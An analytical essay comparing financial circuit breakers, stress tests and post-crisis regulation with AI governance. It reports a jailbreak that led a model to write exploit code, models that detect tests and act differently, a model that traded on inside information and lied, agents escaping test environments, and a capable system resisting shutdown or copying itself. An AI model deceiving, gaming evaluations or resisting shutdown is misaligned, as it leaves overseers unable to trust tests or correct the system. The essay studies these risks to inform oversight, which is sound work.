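An exchange can cancel a trade because it has a ledger of all trades, knows which firm was on each side, has the legal power to cancel, and controls the venue where the trade took place. If any of these is missing, the bad trade stands. For example, the exchanges could not have found the 20,000 trades of 6 May without the ledger, and the buyers could have kept their one-cent shares if the exchanges had lacked the legal power to cancel.

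Whether an exchange can be reversed also depends on what people exchanged. Shares in a company are interchangeable, so a buyer can return exactly what the seller lost, but someone who has learned how to break into a hospital's computers can't give back that knowledge.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A developer that runs a model on its own or rented computers can stop serving it, because users send requests over the internet and never receive the model itself. Anthropic stopped serving two models in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked most help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for selected organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

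Anthropic released both models on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received an order from the US Commerce Department that used export controls to bar access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order came without details of the security concern and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" because of one narrow jailbreak.

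The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who used it to get Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

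The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after it had disappeared. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments by Anthropic, including earlier government access to new models and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes both restrictions as improvised and notes that informal negotiations ended them.

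A government can halt a served model within hours, and the developer can repair it and bring it back, so trading halts do have a counterpart in AI. It is much less clear whether this halt was justified. The technical evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers suspected a political motive because President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

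A published threshold would have prevented some of this suspicion. When a 7 percent fall in an American share index halts trading, nobody suspects the exchange of bias against the companies in it. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. The exchanges similarly improvised a 60 percent threshold before the SEC approved fixed ones. But these scores would be judgements, unlike a share price that everyone can see, and the companies that a halt would hurt are writing the first draft. Thomas would give the power to suspend a released model to a government supervisor acting under a statute, with appeals to the courts.

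The halt also covered only one provider. As the halt ended, a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back*. Users who lost Fable 5 could switch to another model, much as orders moved between exchanges on 6 May.

### Copied weights and finished actions

None of this works once other people have the model weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary portable drive and can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers, and copies soon spread across the internet. A court can order people to delete their copies, but nobody knows who all of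 them are.

Laws can still limit the use of an open-weight model. Thomas proposes that American companies may offer one only if it has passed a test and appears on a public register. This would reach most businesses, but he accepts that blocking doesn't stop a determined user, who is the most worrying kind. Copies also matter more as open models improve. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) suggests that open models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model is halted, something similar may therefore be available to everyone in less than a year. That could still be enough time to repair the most important software flaws.

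The other gap is that withdrawing a model does not undo the answers it has already given, and Fable 5 was available for three days before the order. Anthropic has a kind of ledger, because it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. It could search those records for people who had asked for help with an attack, but they cover only exchanges between the user and the model. If a user had copied attack code and passed it on, Anthropic would have no record of where it went and no way to stop people from using it.

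AI agents, which take actions by themselves, are a more mixed case because only some of their actions can be reversed. A bank can often reverse a payment that an agent made by mistake, and programmers can restore an earlier version of code that an agent changed. These reversals rely on records that the bank and the programmers keep themselves, so they would work just as well after a human error. But if an agent sends out private medical files, the disclosure can't be undone, whatever records exist. And if an agent gets out of its test environment, as some did in 2026, investigators may not know which systems to examine.

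### Circuit breakers for agents and shutdown plans for models

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked, as a question for research, whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She raised the familiar concern that similar models may all sell at once. The Bank is running simulations with the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's central bank to find out which features of an AI agent's design cause herding. For now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

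This borrowing from finance looks sound, mainly because the agents would be trading in financial markets. An exchange already has a ledger and an authority in charge, and a circuit breaker would work on a herd of agents as it does on a herd of people. The ledger shows which firm sent an order but not which model generated it, so an exchange could cut off a firm whose system malfunctioned, as Knight Capital's did in 2012, but not a faulty model that fifty firms were using. For a kill switch to work on a model, firms would have to label their agents' orders by model, and regulators would need the power to block orders with a given label.

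For AI outside the markets, the nearest thing to a resolution plan would be a shutdown plan, which Mehta includes in his Basel-style scheme. The events of June suggest what one should contain:

- A list of every place where the model runs. Anthropic could restore its own products in a day, but access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft needed separate work.
- A way to cut off some users without the rest. An order about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart.
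- A procedure for agents in the middle of a task. If one stops halfway through moving a hospital's records, the records may be in a worse state than if it had never started.
- A replacement, even a weaker one. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.
- Staff who are still allowed to work on the problem. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and so potentially some of the people best able to repair the fault.
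- The conditions for bringing the model back or retiring it for good, and the name of whoever decides.

Planners can assume that a bank won't resist being wound down. Knight's software was badly broken, but it didn't work against the people trying to stop it. A highly capable AI system might, so the means of cutting its power and network access should be beyond its reach, and engineers should test them before release. Even these measures won't be enough if the system has already copied itself to computers that nobody has identified.

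### When people depend on the system

Regulators can tolerate false alarms that trigger a 15-minute trading halt because the halt does little harm, but switching off a widely used AI model may do a great deal. A hospital that uses a model to type up notes can have staff type them again. If it also relies on the model to read scans at night, it may have no radiologist on duty when the model is switched off. Companies that have handed over their customer service or accounts to a model would face similar trouble on a smaller scale.

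Mythos 5 existed to help defenders find software flaws before attackers did. The June order took it away from all of them for two weeks, while attackers who used open models lost nothing. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for foreign partners. The order also kept Fable 5 from anyone who might have misused it, but if Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, that benefit was small. In a case like this, a halt should probably exempt vetted defenders from the start, unless the danger is the model's own behaviour.

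Dependence on a model also raises the amount of evidence that officials will want before they shut it down. Suppose a shutdown would cost $3 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm if the alarm is genuine. It is worth ordering if the chance of that exceeds 3 percent. If hospitals and companies have good backups and the shutdown costs only $300 million, a chance of 0.3 percent is enough. Early evidence about a new kind of failure will usually be weak, so without backups officials might not act in time, and a model might become too important to switch off, as some banks were too important to close.

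Financial authorities are already asking for backups, mainly because of cyberattacks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) has urged banks to make sure they can recover from disruption and their main technology suppliers are resilient. Breeden asks whether important firms should have completely separate standby systems, or whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian programme that began in 2022. A hospital could likewise keep a contract with a second AI supplier. But the second model may have the same weakness as the first, and a government worried about one American developer may restrict another in the same month, as happened in June. For the most important tasks, the safer backup is an older model on the hospital's own computers, or enough trained people to do the work by hand for a few weeks.

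## Tests, and the parties that adapt to them

Backups limit the damage after a system fails, whereas a stress test can reveal a weakness while there is still time to fix it. This makes stress tests attractive for AI, where some failures might be irreversible. Developers and governments already test frontier models before release. But a test is useful only if its results predict what happens outside the test, and financial firms have repeatedly found ways to get good results without becoming safer.

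### From scenario to capital plan

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the law professor Kathryn Judge explains bank stress tests to people who evaluate AI. The regulator writes a scenario, usually a deep recession in which unemployment rises and assets lose value. The bank supplies data about its business, and the regulator uses its own model to estimate how much capital the bank would have left. If that estimate is too low, the regulator usually makes the bank keep money it would otherwise pay to shareholders. Banks also run tests with their own tools, which show the regulator how well they manage risk.

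Suppose a bank has capital of 9. In the test's scenario, its loans lose 8 over two years and the rest of its business earns 3, which leaves 4. If the regulator requires 6, the bank has to make up the missing 2, perhaps by cancelling a dividend.

The first big stress tests, in early 2009, covered the 19 largest American banks, which held about two-thirds of the country's bank assets. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) describes how the tests worked. In the severe scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3 percent in 2009, house prices fell another 22 percent and unemployment reached 8.9 percent. The banks first estimated their own losses, and then more than 150 supervisors, economists and other specialists challenged those estimates and made their own. Because every bank answered the same questions at the same time, one that predicted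 unusually small losses stood out. Banks that were short of capital had until November to make up the shortfall.

Judge thinks the tests were credible largely because the Treasury could already draw on the $700 billion rescue fund to cover any shortfall that private investors wouldn't. Regulators hesitate to publish bad news about a bank if they can't contain the consequences. AI regulators would have a similar problem with a model already in wide use, since announcing a serious weakness might alert attackers before anyone could fix it. A weakness found before release is easier to deal with, because the developer can repair the model or withhold it.

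Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025), which introduces the series that includes Judge's study, contrasts two kinds of testing. Aircraft and medicines must pass strict tests before anyone may use them, which is safer but slow. In bank supervision and cybersecurity, officials may use tests more to learn about risk than to enforce rules. That description fits American banks only loosely, since shareholders can lose their dividend if their bank does badly on a test. This second approach would suit Microsoft better, since it sells AI. But if a model might cause irreversible harm, learning about the risk is not enough unless somebody can stop the release.

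### What investors learned in 2009

To check whether investors learned anything new from the 2009 tests, Peristiani and colleagues measured how far bank share prices moved beyond what would be expected from the rest of the market.

Eighteen of the tested banks had traded shares, and nine of these were found to be short of capital. The first announcement of the tests, in February, had no clear effect on either group. Two weeks later, Bernanke told Congress that the results would not lead to nationalisation, and the Treasury explained how it would supply capital. Shares in the nine weak banks then made unusually large gains, while shares in the other nine did not. Investors had apparently already worked out which banks were weak. They knew less about the size of the shortfalls, and when the results came out in May, shares in banks with larger shortfalls than the market seemed to expect did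 worse. The journal version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), reports the same result.

Other researchers have found no effect of the 2009 results on share prices, and the evidence on later tests is mixed. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), two Federal Reserve economists, compared how the prices of different assets reacted to American stress tests and concluded that investors use the results to judge banks' resilience as well as to predict their dividends.

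On balance, the tests probably informed investors. But a price reaction shows only that investors believed the results, and people had also believed an earlier American stress test.

### The tests that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans in mid-2008. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to set the capital they needed to survive ten bad years. Three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, had concluded in a series called *Fannie Mae Papers* that companies meeting this requirement had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters that the requirement was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion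 from the Treasury. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) reconstructed what went wrong in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*.

Some of the reported capital didn't exist. OFHEO forced Fannie Mae to correct its accounts, which then showed that the company's capital had been below the legal minimum in 2002 and 2003. The larger problem was that OFHEO had fitted its model to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In that data, a borrower with a loan of over 90 percent of the home's value was about four times as likely to default as one with a loan of under 60 percent. By the end of 2008, that had risen to 16 times. Actual defaults during the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted.

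Frame and colleagues re-ran the test on the companies' 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of their business, keeping OFHEO's scenario but improving the model.

| Version of the model | When losses first exceed the legal minimum capital | Estimated loss per $100 of mortgages at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | $0.51 |
| Updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | $1.70 |
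| Updated, with more data on borrowers and local conditions | Second quarter of 2007 | $3.70 |

The scenario was also too mild. It assumed house prices would fall 11 percent from peak to trough, but they fell 18 percent. It also had prices rising for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default. With the real fall in prices and the best model, the test would have shown a shortage in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. Frame and colleagues are fair to OFHEO about the 11 percent, since almost nobody expected a larger fall. A test harsh enough to rule out every failure might also cost more than it saved.

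The improved test would still have given a late warning, because it covered only mortgages the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. A test of an AI model has the same gap if the developer later gives the model new tools or connects it to new systems.

OFHEO had legal and political reasons for leaving the model alone. The law required a test that anyone with the data could repeat, so the agency published every equation, and each change would have needed a formal round of public comment. Changes would also have hurt the agency politically. The two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year. When it investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget required that its director be replaced before it could spend the money.

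### How people adapt to a measure

OFHEO's model went out of date partly because mortgage lending changed. A measure can also fail because people respond to it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. Suppose a regulator notices that banks with 10 percent of their assets in cash at the end of a quarter rarely fail, and makes that level compulsory. A weak bank can meet the requirement without becoming any safer by borrowing cash on the last day of the quarter and returning it the next morning.

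Robert Lucas made a related criticism of economic models in 1976. People change their behaviour when policy changes, so a model fitted to their behaviour under the old policy may be wrong about the new one. In the example, banks had no reason to borrow cash for one night until the rule existed, so the regulator could not have foreseen the borrowing from any amount of old data.

Credit ratings before 2008 had both problems. The banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies helped design the products they would later judge. Suppose an agency's model predicts that a pool of mortgages will almost never lose more than 20 percent if the borrowers have good credit scores. A bank can then sell top-rated claims on the safest 80 percent of the pool. If the model doesn't account for whether anyone checked the borrowers' incomes, the bank can fill the pool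 with loans to people who have good scores but unchecked incomes, which raises the risk without changing the rating.

Large banks could adapt more directly after regulators let them calculate their own risk weights. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined German loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks that used their own models predicted fewer defaults than later occurred, and those with more to gain understated the risk more. The banks also charged relatively high interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the real risk.

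The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards, responded in 2017 with an output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but they can't lower its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. If the standard method gives 200 and the bank's own models give 100, the bank must use 145. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, it needs 11.6 in capital instead of 8. The floor is crude and penalises a bank whose assets really are that safe, but it works without anyone having to prove that a bank's model is dishonest.

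AI regulation could include this kind of floor. If a model does well in tests, regulators might let its developer relax some precautions, such as limits on what the model can access, but never all of them. The case for a floor is stronger in AI than in banking because AI tests can also go wrong in another way.

### When the tested system can respond

In each of these financial cases, it was people who adapted to the tests. Bankers chose which loans to put in the pool and which estimates to report, and a court could fine or jail them for fraud. Examining a loan doesn't change how likely the borrower is to repay it, so an examiner with full access to honest records can find out what a bank owns.

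An AI model may behave differently because someone is testing it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, reports that frontier models have recognised tests and acted differently in them. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists who know the rules on bank models well, describe this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* as a source of risk with "no banking analogue".

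Suppose a model takes some harmful action in 5 percent of the real situations that invite it, but never when it detects a test, and it detects nine tests in ten. Testers will see the action in only 0.5 percent of their trials. Running 100,000 trials instead of 1,000 would make their estimate more precise but no closer to 5 percent. Any score built on such results has the same error, including the red-team hours and robustness score that Mehta proposes.

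A model that treats tests and real use alike can still mislead its testers if the tests are too short. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula banks use for expected losses on loans, and they work out the chance of at least one harmful action in a task as

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step and T is the number of steps. If h is 0.1 percent, a 20-step test catches the problem about 2 percent of the time. In a 1,000-step task the chance of harm is about 63 percent. The formula keeps h the same at every step, which a real task may not, but it explains why a good record on short tasks says little about long ones.

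Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, argues that bonuses and the threat of jail, which influence people, don't influence an AI system, so "we don't know how to incentivise AI". A supervisor who once watched only the bank's staff would now also have to watch the AI system they use. As an example, Danielsson cites an experiment in which researchers told a language model to obey securities law and maximise profit. It traded on inside information and then lied about it.

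Fines and prison still matter to the people who build and deploy an AI system. Developers can also retrain a model, which gives them more direct control over it than any regulator has over a banker. But the success of retraining depends on how good the tests that guide it are. If a model behaves well only in situations it recognises as tests, its developer may wrongly believe the training has worked.

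### AI systems on both sides of a run

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model a bank run in which some of the investors are AI systems. Each investor either stays or runs. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, and b is larger than c. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, a number that each of them can observe only roughly. AI systems always get out in time if they run, whereas people succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of AI investors, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below

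θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c/b is 0.4 and people get out half the time. The threshold is 0.2 with no AI investors, 0.3 when AI replaces half of the investors, and 0.4 when it replaces all of them. A market that could survive losing a quarter of its investors is safe with no AI investors but suffers a run when half are AI, even though the underlying assets are the same. AI investors are faster, so they do more damage when they leave, which gives everyone else more reason to leave early.

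In this model, better information makes runs more complete, because investors on the same side of the threshold all act alike, but it does not move the threshold. If AI systems also rely on the same public data, calm and panic can both become self-fulfilling, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that the likelihood of a crisis depends on how well the authorities engage with AI. They want central banks to have their own AI systems. These could query private firms' systems about how they would react to a planned intervention, combine the answers and query them again. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people, but it was much slower and had fewer rounds. Danielsson and Uthemann also recommend emergency lending that starts automatically. If trading systems can predict that the central bank will step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount,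 a strategy that pays only after a larger fall is pointless.

The advice is sensible, but the equations support it only indirectly because their only players are investors. The authorities appear afterwards, in an argument about how their actions would change investors' choices. Danielsson and Uthemann also warn that advanced systems might anticipate regulators and find ways around trading halts. Similarly, if a bank's system learned that its answers to the central bank's questions affected what the central bank would buy, Lucas's criticism would apply to those answers too.

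### What examiners can do with a model but not with a banker

A regulator can't rerun September 2008 to see whether more capital would have saved Lehman Brothers, but testers can copy an AI model exactly and run the copies through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail each time. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, they can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided the trials resemble real use. After a repair, they can repeat all the trials. A banker under investigation has had time to consult a lawyer, but after an AI accident, investigators can question the same version of the model that caused it.

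Testers with enough access can also record every calculation a model makes while it produces an answer, and researchers can partly interpret some of the patterns. Nobody can do this with a trader's brain. Danielsson calls the explanations a model gives for its actions partial and often misleading, and he is right to distrust them. Inspecting the model's calculations provides a different kind of evidence because it doesn't rely on those explanations. But this evidence is still too incomplete to show that a model is safe, and outside testers often don't get the access they need.

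A developer can also check its tests against records of real use. In the earlier example, testers saw a harmful action in 0.5 percent of trials, and users would encounter it in 5 percent of comparable cases. A developer that compared the two figures would learn that its tests were unreliable. This check works for small failures, but not for an action so harmful that its first occurrence outside a test is the catastrophe.

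Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion mathematically. In their model, no amount of monitoring makes up for a lack of prevention when harm is irreversible. This result depends heavily on their assumption that reviewers can't intercept the harmful action in time. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that acts in milliseconds, but less so for one that needs a person's approval for every large payment.

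They also see more use in AI for reverse stress testing, which banks already practise. Examiners start with a bank's failure and work out what could have caused it, whereas in an ordinary test they start with a scenario and work out what it would do to the bank. For an AI agent, they might start with the destruction of a hospital's records and work back to the permissions the agent would need. If the agent can delete both the records and the backups, they can remove one of those permissions without settling whether the agent would ever misuse it. This is probably the most useful method AI evaluators can take from bank testing, because the result doesn't depend on how the model behaves while they are watching. But the examiners need to know all the routes to the failure, and a very capable system might find one they had missed.

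### How much to keep secret

Some writers on AI evaluation conclude from the history of bank testing that examiners should keep the details of their tests secret, so that developers can't build models to pass them. The Fannie Mae case seems to support this only in part. OFHEO published everything and the test failed, but Frame and colleagues mainly blame publication for making OFHEO's model too hard to change. They add that publication would have let the companies take risks that the model didn't capture, and that it gave them less reason to improve their own methods. They don't show that the companies deliberately designed their business around the equations.

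The 2009 tests support the opposite view. Officials published their assumptions and methods as well as the results, which helped investors to trust the results. Disclosure was also fairly safe, because the tests examined loans that the banks had already made. Once a test becomes annual, a bank has a year to rearrange its business before the next one. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) therefore recommends more disclosure in general but warns that there can be too much, because of strategic behaviour.

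Secrecy also has drawbacks. Reason (2024) reported that banks and business groups sued the Federal Reserve that Christmas Eve, complaining that it kept its models secret and hadn't sought public comment on its scenarios. They stood to gain from an easier test, but their complaint was fair, since a bank's dividends can depend on a calculation it can't check. A secret AI test that kept a product off the market would provoke the same objection, and outside researchers couldn't check it for mistakes.

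So there is a strong case for keeping the individual test questions secret, but a weak one for hiding almost anything else. A regulator can publish which dangers it tests for, what result counts as a failure and what happens after one, while keeping the questions private and replacing them often. It can also publish some of the questions. If a model gets 95 percent of the published questions right but only 70 percent of equally hard private ones, the difference suggests its developer has trained it to the test. Independent reviewers could see the private questions under a duty of confidence. The regulator would also need the legal power to change its questions quickly, which OFHEO in practice lacked, and a budget that the companies it tests can't threaten.

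Keeping test questions private helps less when a model can recognise tests. Secrecy keeps the questions from the developer, but the model has to see them to take the test, and it may notice that the situation looks artificial even if the questions are new to it. A pass should therefore count for less than it does in banking, and it should not be the only basis for granting a dangerous permission.

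## How well rules written after crises worked in finance

When a stress test misses a weakness, as OFHEO's did, a crisis usually exposes it and governments then change the rules. Anyone who wants to govern AI the same way has to assume this worked reasonably well in finance. Each round of reform protected banks better against the kind of crisis they had just been through. But the new rules took years to arrive and often weakened afterwards, and some of the danger moved to firms the rules didn't cover.

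### From crisis to rule

The panic of October 1907 centred on New York's trust companies, which did much of what banks did under lighter rules. The United States had no central bank, so the financier J. P. Morgan organised emergency loans from other bankers. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later. After the crash of 1929, about 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Congress did not insure bank deposits or make companies disclose their finances to buyers of new shares until 1933, after Franklin Roosevelt took office.

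| Crisis | Response | Law or agreement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic of October 1907 | Federal Reserve | December 1913 | November 1914 |
| Crash of October 1929 and the bank failures that followed | Deposit insurance | June 1933 | January 1934 |
| Collapse of September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | July 2010 | In stages; the Volcker Rule, which stops banks from trading for their own profit, in July 2015 |
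| Collapse of September 2008 | Basel III | Late 2010 | In stages, over five to ten years for some key provisions |

Dodd-Frank took effect slowly because Congress left much of the detail to regulators. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano notes in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that the act called for 400 new rules and that regulators had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary.

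Scholars disagree about whether Congress needs a crisis to reform finance, but the evidence suggests that a crisis makes reform more likely and isn't always necessary. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, examined 25 important American banking laws from 1927 to 2010. Ten passed during a banking crisis or within two years of its end, and 15 passed at other times. The crisis periods covered only 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed about one important law every two years during them and one every four years otherwise. The crisis laws also contained more regulation. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, used citations to rank laws and found that crises explain the passage of securities laws well but banking laws much less well. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) traces seven major laws and finds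 that close elections, a merger of giant banks and a pandemic also set off reform. Saka, Campos and colleagues (2019), in *Financial Crises and Liberalization*, found across 94 countries that governments tended to re-regulate finance after crises.

### How reforms weaken

The law professor John Coffee's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) offers one theory for why reform waits for a crisis and later fades, a pattern he calls the regulatory sine curve. The theory draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, well-organised groups usually beat large, scattered ones in politics. Suppose a rule would cost ten banks $1 billion a year each and save 300 million people an average of $100 a year each. The public would gain $30 billion a year and the banks would lose $10 billion. But each bank could justify spending hundreds of millions on lobbying against the rule, while hardly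 anyone would study bank regulation to save $100.

A crisis briefly removes the banks' advantage, because voters are angry and a politician who organises them can win credit for a new law. Once voters lose interest, the industry lobbies regulators for exemptions, enforcement slackens, and legislators eventually repeal parts of the law. Coffee calls the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan" because even groups that usually speak for investors, such as unions and pension funds, may oppose rules that would reduce lending and employment.

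In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) traces this curve through three centuries. After shares in Britain's South Sea Company collapsed in 1720, Parliament banned companies without a royal charter, and the ban lasted until the Industrial Revolution. The American laws of the 1930s survived almost unchanged for half a century, but Dodd-Frank began to weaken within a few years. Coffee suggests that the public understood the later law less well and had no clear villain to blame. The industry could also argue that deregulation would make loans easier to get, which almost everyone likes.

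The rules on bankers' pay fared worst. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still paid $5.33 billion in bonuses. Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrain pay that encouraged reckless risk-taking. They proposed rules in 2011 and circulated new ones in 2016, but had adopted none by 2018.

In 2018 Congress also raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee conceded that $50 billion had probably been too low, but pointed out that Countrywide, the largest subprime lender before 2008, fell between the two thresholds. So did Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets when it failed five years later. Stricter supervision might have caught its problems, though a stress test alone probably wouldn't have. The bank lost money on bonds that fell in value as interest rates rose, and the Federal Reserve's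 severe scenario for 2022 assumed that rates would stay low.

Coffee's view that European reforms were safer, because no single party or election controls EU law, now looks less certain. In *The next financial crisis could spiral into mutual destruction*, the economists Brunnermeier and Landau (2026) report that the United States has softened its limits on bank borrowing and that the EU is debating a similar change to keep its banks competitive. Their explanation resembles Coffee's: "Efficiency has a natural constituency; resilience does not." Capital buffers cost banks money every day, but their benefit appears only in a crisis, which the buffers may prevent. The buffers therefore look more wasteful the longer banks go without a crisis.

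### Whether crisis laws are badly made

Romano worries more about the quality of the laws than about their later erosion. Legislators have to act before anyone knows what went wrong. Congress had set up an official inquiry into the causes of the crisis, but it passed Dodd-Frank in July 2010, six months before the inquiry reported. Romano argues that legislators have no time to design anything, so they adopt proposals that somebody had already prepared for another problem.

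Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. The act made companies pay an auditor to check their internal financial controls. Congress had copied this requirement from a 1991 law on banks without working out what it would cost other businesses, and took eight years to exempt the smallest ones. Dodd-Frank left out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although they were at the centre of the mortgage crisis.

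Romano's own evidence shows that haste can't be the whole explanation. Bank regulators spent six years negotiating Basel II, the international standard before Basel III, with expert staff and little public pressure. Yet Basel II required so little capital against mortgages and government bonds that banks around the world had reason to buy large amounts of both, so when American mortgages went bad, the damage was global. Romano blames political bargaining between countries and the way firms change their behaviour in response to each new rule. Both problems can spoil a rule made in calm years, so every financial rule probably needs a later check, whether or not it followed a crisis.

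Romano's remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. She suggests five or six years, by which time people should understand the crisis better and have some evidence of the law's effects. A panel of independent experts would judge the law against criteria that Congress set at the start, and Congress would have to vote on the panel's recommendation. Romano would also give regulators more freedom to grant exemptions and try out rules on a small scale. She cites the 35 American states that adopted sunset reviews of their agencies in the 1970s. The reviews abolished no major agency but improved how agencies worked, although she acknowledges that the research is limited.

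### What to do before the next crisis

Coffee objects that a sunset review would come when the public had stopped paying attention, so the industry would control it. He also thinks regulators usually correct bad provisions anyway. Romano replies that these claims conflict, since regulators under the industry's influence would not make sensible corrections. She adds that unions, pension funds and shareholders' lawyers also lobby in quiet times, that businesses often disagree with one another, and that public hearings are harder for an industry to control than rule-making inside an agency.

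The conflict between Coffee's two claims is smaller than Romano suggests. An industry lobbies to remove whatever costs it money, which will include both mistakes and useful protections. A sunset clause also means that a law lapses if legislators do nothing. Romano observes that American laws are hard to repeal because a bill must pass committees, both chambers of Congress and the president. A renewal bill would face the same obstacles, and her compulsory vote would remove only the committees. With a five-year clause, Dodd-Frank would have expired without renewal on 21 July 2015, the day the Volcker Rule took effect.

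A reformer who agreed with Coffee would therefore have a strong bill ready, pass it while voters were angry and make it hard to undo, whereas one who agreed with Romano would pass something temporary and spend the next few years finding out what had happened. It might be best to keep Romano's expert panel and compulsory vote but let the law continue if Congress failed to agree. Ohlrogge concludes from the history of banking law that reformers should not save their efforts for the aftermath of a crisis.

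### How the system performed in 2008 and 2020

The political scientist Daniel Drezner (2012) gives the most favourable verdict in *The Irony of Global Economic Governance*, that "the system worked." World industrial output and trade fell faster at the start of the 2008 crisis than after the crash of 1929. But four years later, output was 10 percent above its starting level, whereas four years after the 1929 crash it was a third below. Trade was up 5 percent, compared with a fall of 25 percent after 1929. Drezner credits central banks, which cut interest rates together and lent one another currency, and international bodies that helped to keep trade open. According to Brookings' *How the World Stopped Another Great Depression*, he considers the collapse of such cooperation in the 1930s a main reason the Depression became so deep. Even the reviewer who criticised his later book in Boston Review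 agreed that the world had avoided a second Great Depression.

This verdict is mostly about how governments handled the crisis, since few of the rules written after 2008 were yet in force. It is also some evidence that earlier reforms helped. The Federal Reserve, deposit insurance and the International Monetary Fund were all created in the decades after the panic of 1907, and all three helped contain the panic of 2008, though none prevented it. Avoiding another Depression is also a low standard, and Drezner acknowledges that rich countries recovered slowly.

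The first severe test of the new rules came in March 2020. As Covid-19 spread, banks lent companies hundreds of billions of dollars under existing credit lines, and no large bank failed. Banks had entered the year with much more capital than in 2007, which helped, but it is hard to say how much. Governments also supported wages and small firms, so many borrowers who would have defaulted kept paying. It is not known whether the banks could have absorbed the losses without that help.

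Central banks also had to rescue the market for US Treasury bonds, normally the safest asset, because investors who wanted cash were selling even these. Brunnermeier and Landau trace part of the trouble to hedge funds that had bought Treasury bonds with short-term repo loans, the kind of borrowing that had ruined Bear Stearns. Banks might once have steadied the market by buying, but they had partly withdrawn from it. The rules that protected banks had contributed to this withdrawal by making the trading more expensive, and so had helped make the bond market more fragile.

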